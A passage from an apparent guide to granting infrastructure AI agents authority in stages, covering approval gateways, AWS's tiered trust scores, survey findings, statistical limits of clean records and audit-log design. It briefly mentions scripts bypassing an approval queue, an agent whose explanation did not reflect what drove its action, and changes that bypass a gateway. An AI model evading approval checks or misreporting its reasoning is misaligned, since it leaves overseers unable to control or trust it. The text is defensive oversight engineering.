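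A service can also fail while still responding, so the second test should include slow, empty and garbled responses. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports two safeguards in its author's own systems that failed in this way, though both would have looked sound in a design document. A rule against changing code before reproducing the fault stopped working when a program it relied on was missing. Scripts could also bypass an approval queue because some of its components were missing.

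The KedgeFlow tests by He and Yu covered altered and simultaneous requests. An operator should also restore the gateway's storage from an old backup and present an approval that a worker used after the backup was made. If the gateway accepts it, the recovery procedure has to cancel every outstanding approval before the gateway starts again.

The size of the data store matters because a small one makes recovery look easy. The online shop might pass the test if it recovers within four hours and loses no more than five minutes of orders. The four hours should start at the deletion, so that they include the time people take to notice it.

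A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same request, so one test can settle a case that might not come up in years of good behaviour by the agent. Faults that depend on timing need many tests. Reviewers, whether people or models, also need many tests because their answers vary, and reviewers in the approval experiments missed some dangerous requests. An operator can measure a reviewer's miss rate by adding known-bad proposals that have no effect if approved, and should decide beforehand what rate is acceptable. The operator should repeat all the tests whenever the gateway, its rules or its credentials change.

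### From advice to unattended writes

After the safeguards pass, the operator can extend the agent's authority in stages:

1. The agent has read access and gives advice, and people make every change themselves.
2. The agent writes down the exact change it would make before it can see what the engineer decided. Nothing runs, and the operator compares the two.
3. The agent submits changes through the gateway, and a person approves each one.
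4. The agent makes a few kinds of change without asking.

Each kind of action should move through the stages separately. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that hundreds of clean service restarts don't show whether the agent can safely replace a credential. In the shop, restarts of the checkout service might reach the fourth stage while volume deletions never get beyond the third.

The comparison in the second stage takes engineers little effort, but the engineers are not always right, so somebody has to examine the disagreements instead of counting each one against the agent. The operator also has to keep the proposals that people rejected or ignored, because a record of only the changes that ran would leave out the agent's worst ideas.

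In the third stage, the approval rate can overstate an agent's reliability because reviewers correct some proposals before approving them. Suppose an agent proposes 100 volume enlargements, and reviewers correct the target in 8 and then approve all 100. The approval rate is 100%, but without the reviewers the agent would have enlarged the wrong volume 8 times. The share of proposals approved without changes, here 92%, is a better guide. One practitioner has suggested about 95% as the threshold for more authority, but according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* no measurement supports that figure. That threshold could also allow one wrong target in 20, which is far too many for an action that can destroy data.

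### Promotion and demotion at AWS

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* turns this idea into an automatic system. It gives each agent a score from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions, combining accuracy (25%), safety, consistency and compliance (20% each) and efficiency (15%). The score determines the agent's tier:

| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| T1, Probation | 0–40 | Read and list |
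| T2, Supervised | 41–70 | Also write, with a person approving high-risk actions |
| T3, Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| T4, Autonomous | 91–100 | Everything, with an audit afterwards |

Every agent starts in T1, however well it did in tests. Promotion is slow because the score has to stay at least 5 points above the bottom of the next tier for the whole window of 50 actions. To enter T3, for example, an agent needs at least 76 throughout, but it keeps the tier until its score falls to 71. The gap prevents an agent near a boundary from switching back and forth between tiers. Demotion is immediate if the agent's safety score drops below a separate floor or the system detects prompt injection.

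Without the separate floor, an agent that scored 60 for safety and 100 for everything else would have an overall score of 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 100 = 92, enough to stay in T4. Operators' decisions also limit the safety score. If they reject 30% of an agent's proposals, it cannot exceed 70.

A gateway outside the agent's process enforces the tiers and omits forbidden tools from the list the agent receives. The system also adds a few artificial requests, whose correct responses are known, to live traffic to detect a decline in the agent's performance early. In an emergency, an operator can block every tool call with one policy.

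The design has some weaknesses for infrastructure. An agent in T1 can only read, so it earns its first write permission on a record with no writes. A period in which the agent proposes writes for comparison, without executing them, would fill that gap. One score also covers every kind of action, so an agent could reach T4 by restarting services and then be allowed to delete databases. An operator could avoid this by keeping a separate score for each kind of action, though 50 actions would still be a short record. AWS presents the system as a pattern to copy and gives no results from its use.

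### How teams constrain deployed agents

Most teams seem to supervise their agents closely. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 agents in production or pilot use between April and November 2025. They found that 68% of the agents ran for at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and that 74% of the teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Interviewed teams often released an agent to their own employees first, because mistakes did less harm there and people could watch the agent more closely.

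The respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks, and their agents worked in many fields, most commonly finance and technology. Agents have also become more capable since the survey. The survey is therefore better evidence of what careful teams did in 2025 than of how much freedom infrastructure agents have now.

Some operations teams were still cautious in 2026. TechTarget's *Datadog shops* quotes Junghun Kim, an engineer at the games company Krafton, who told a conference in June that AI can still misjudge an incident and that an action "that's hard to roll back" is too risky. Krafton uses AI to help its engineers find the causes of incidents and write reports. Others were willing to let AI do more. TechTarget's *DASH 2026* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 400 respondents by the analyst firm Omdia, in which 86% said they were comfortable letting AI make low-risk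 configuration changes on its own. The two positions are compatible, because Kim objects to changes that are hard to reverse.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the shop's agent has made 300 writes without doing any harm. If each write has the same chance *p* of being harmful, independently of the others, the chance of *n* clean writes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that the record still allows, at 95% confidence, is the one that satisfies:

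(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For 300 writes, this gives *p* = 1%. In other words, an agent that does harm once in every 100 writes would still produce a clean record of this length about 5% of the time. For large *n*, the answer is close to 3/*n*. At 200 writes a day, the figures are:

| Clean writes | Time to collect them | Highest rate still allowed | Harmful writes at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 hours | 5.8% | 12 a day |
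| 300 | 1.5 days | 1% | 2 a day |
| 3,000 | 15 days | 0.1% | 1 every 5 days |
| 30,000 | 150 days | 0.01% | 1 every 50 days |

The first row covers a period as long as AWS's scoring window. The shop needs about 30,000 writes with no harmful ones, or 150 days' worth, to bound the harmful-write rate at 1 in 10,000. The true rate may be much lower than the bound, but the shop can't establish that from the record. If one of the 300 writes had been harmful, the bound would be about 1.6% instead of 1%.

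Evidence accumulates much more slowly for rare actions. In the earlier example, only 2 of the 200 daily writes were deletions, so the shop would need 150 days to collect 300 clean deletions and about 41 years to collect 30,000. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* concludes that an action whose failures are rare and serious may never earn more authority from its local record, even if every outcome so far has been good. This is another reason to make deletions recoverable and to keep requiring a person's approval for them.

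Real records are also weaker evidence than the formula suggests. If an agent restarts 100 servers because of one diagnosis, those restarts succeed or fail together and are closer to one trial than to 100. Running the same 30 test incidents ten times each does not give 300 independent trials. A write counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed any harm it caused. If staff discover after three weeks that the agent shortened a backup period, the operator has to correct the record.

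### When the model or the work changes

The formula assumes that future writes resemble the recorded ones. A new model breaks this assumption, because the old model made the 30,000 clean writes. The new model may be better on average and still make a mistake that the old one never made. Pan and colleagues found that upgrades could break existing workflows, so some teams kept older models running alongside new ones. Changing the prompt, the tools or the harness breaks the formula's assumption too. A 150-day record is hard to complete when model providers release new versions every few months.

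An agent's track record is weaker evidence once its workload changes, even if the agent stays the same. In SREGym's tests without noise, Claude Code's combined score fell by more than half from familiar problems to new ones. If the shop moves its orders to a different kind of database, the agent's old record covers work it no longer does.

In AWS's design, every change to the prompt, configuration or tools triggers a set of tests that includes prompt injection and attempts to extract data. One unauthorised tool call in those tests blocks the release. This catches some bad versions, but passing a few dozen tests cannot replace a record of thousands of clean writes. The operator can move the changed agent back to compared proposals or approved writes and run it on the same incidents as the old version. Differences are easier to see this way than in separate records. Safeguard test results mostly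 remain valid, since the gateway refuses a bad request whichever model wrote it. The exception is a model that approves requests, which needs to be measured again when it changes.

### What the audit record must contain

Promotion, demotion and incident reviews all depend on knowing what happened. A reviewer should be able to reconstruct one change from the record without asking the agent or the people involved. For the 40 GB that the shop's agent added to volume 7, the record could contain:

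| Question | What the record needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who started it? | The person or schedule, every agent in the chain, and the versions of the model, prompt and tools | Disk alert at 02:08, operations agent, release 14 |
| What did the agent know? | Each piece of evidence, with its source and time | Volume 7 at 97%, read at 02:10 |
| What did it propose? | The exact operation and target, the earlier state, and any edits by a reviewer | Add 40 GB to volume 7, now 500 GB, version 31; no edits |
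| Who or what allowed it? | The stage or tier in force, the policy version, the approver and what the approver saw | Approved writes, policy 12, engineer on call, 02:14 |
| What did the gateway send? | The request, its idempotency key and the credential's identifier, but never the secret itself | Request 88, sent at 02:15 |
| What happened? | The target's response, its state afterwards, and any later reversal or incident | 540 GB at 02:16, no reversal |

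AWS records each action under Think, Plan, Act, Observe and Score. The Think entry holds the agent's reasoning, which can help a reviewer find a misunderstanding but may not describe what led to the action, as with the explanation PocketOS's agent gave. The other entries should therefore come from the gateway and the target, and the agent must not be able to edit them. To avoid showing only the agent's successes, the record must also include changes the gateway refused and proposals that expired.

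An operator can test the record by choosing a past change at random and giving its entries to an engineer who had no part in it. The record passes if the engineer can identify the approver, the evidence and the exact effect, and explain how to reverse the change. The engineer should then check the cloud provider's log for the same day. Any change by the agent that appears in that log but not in the record bypassed the gateway.
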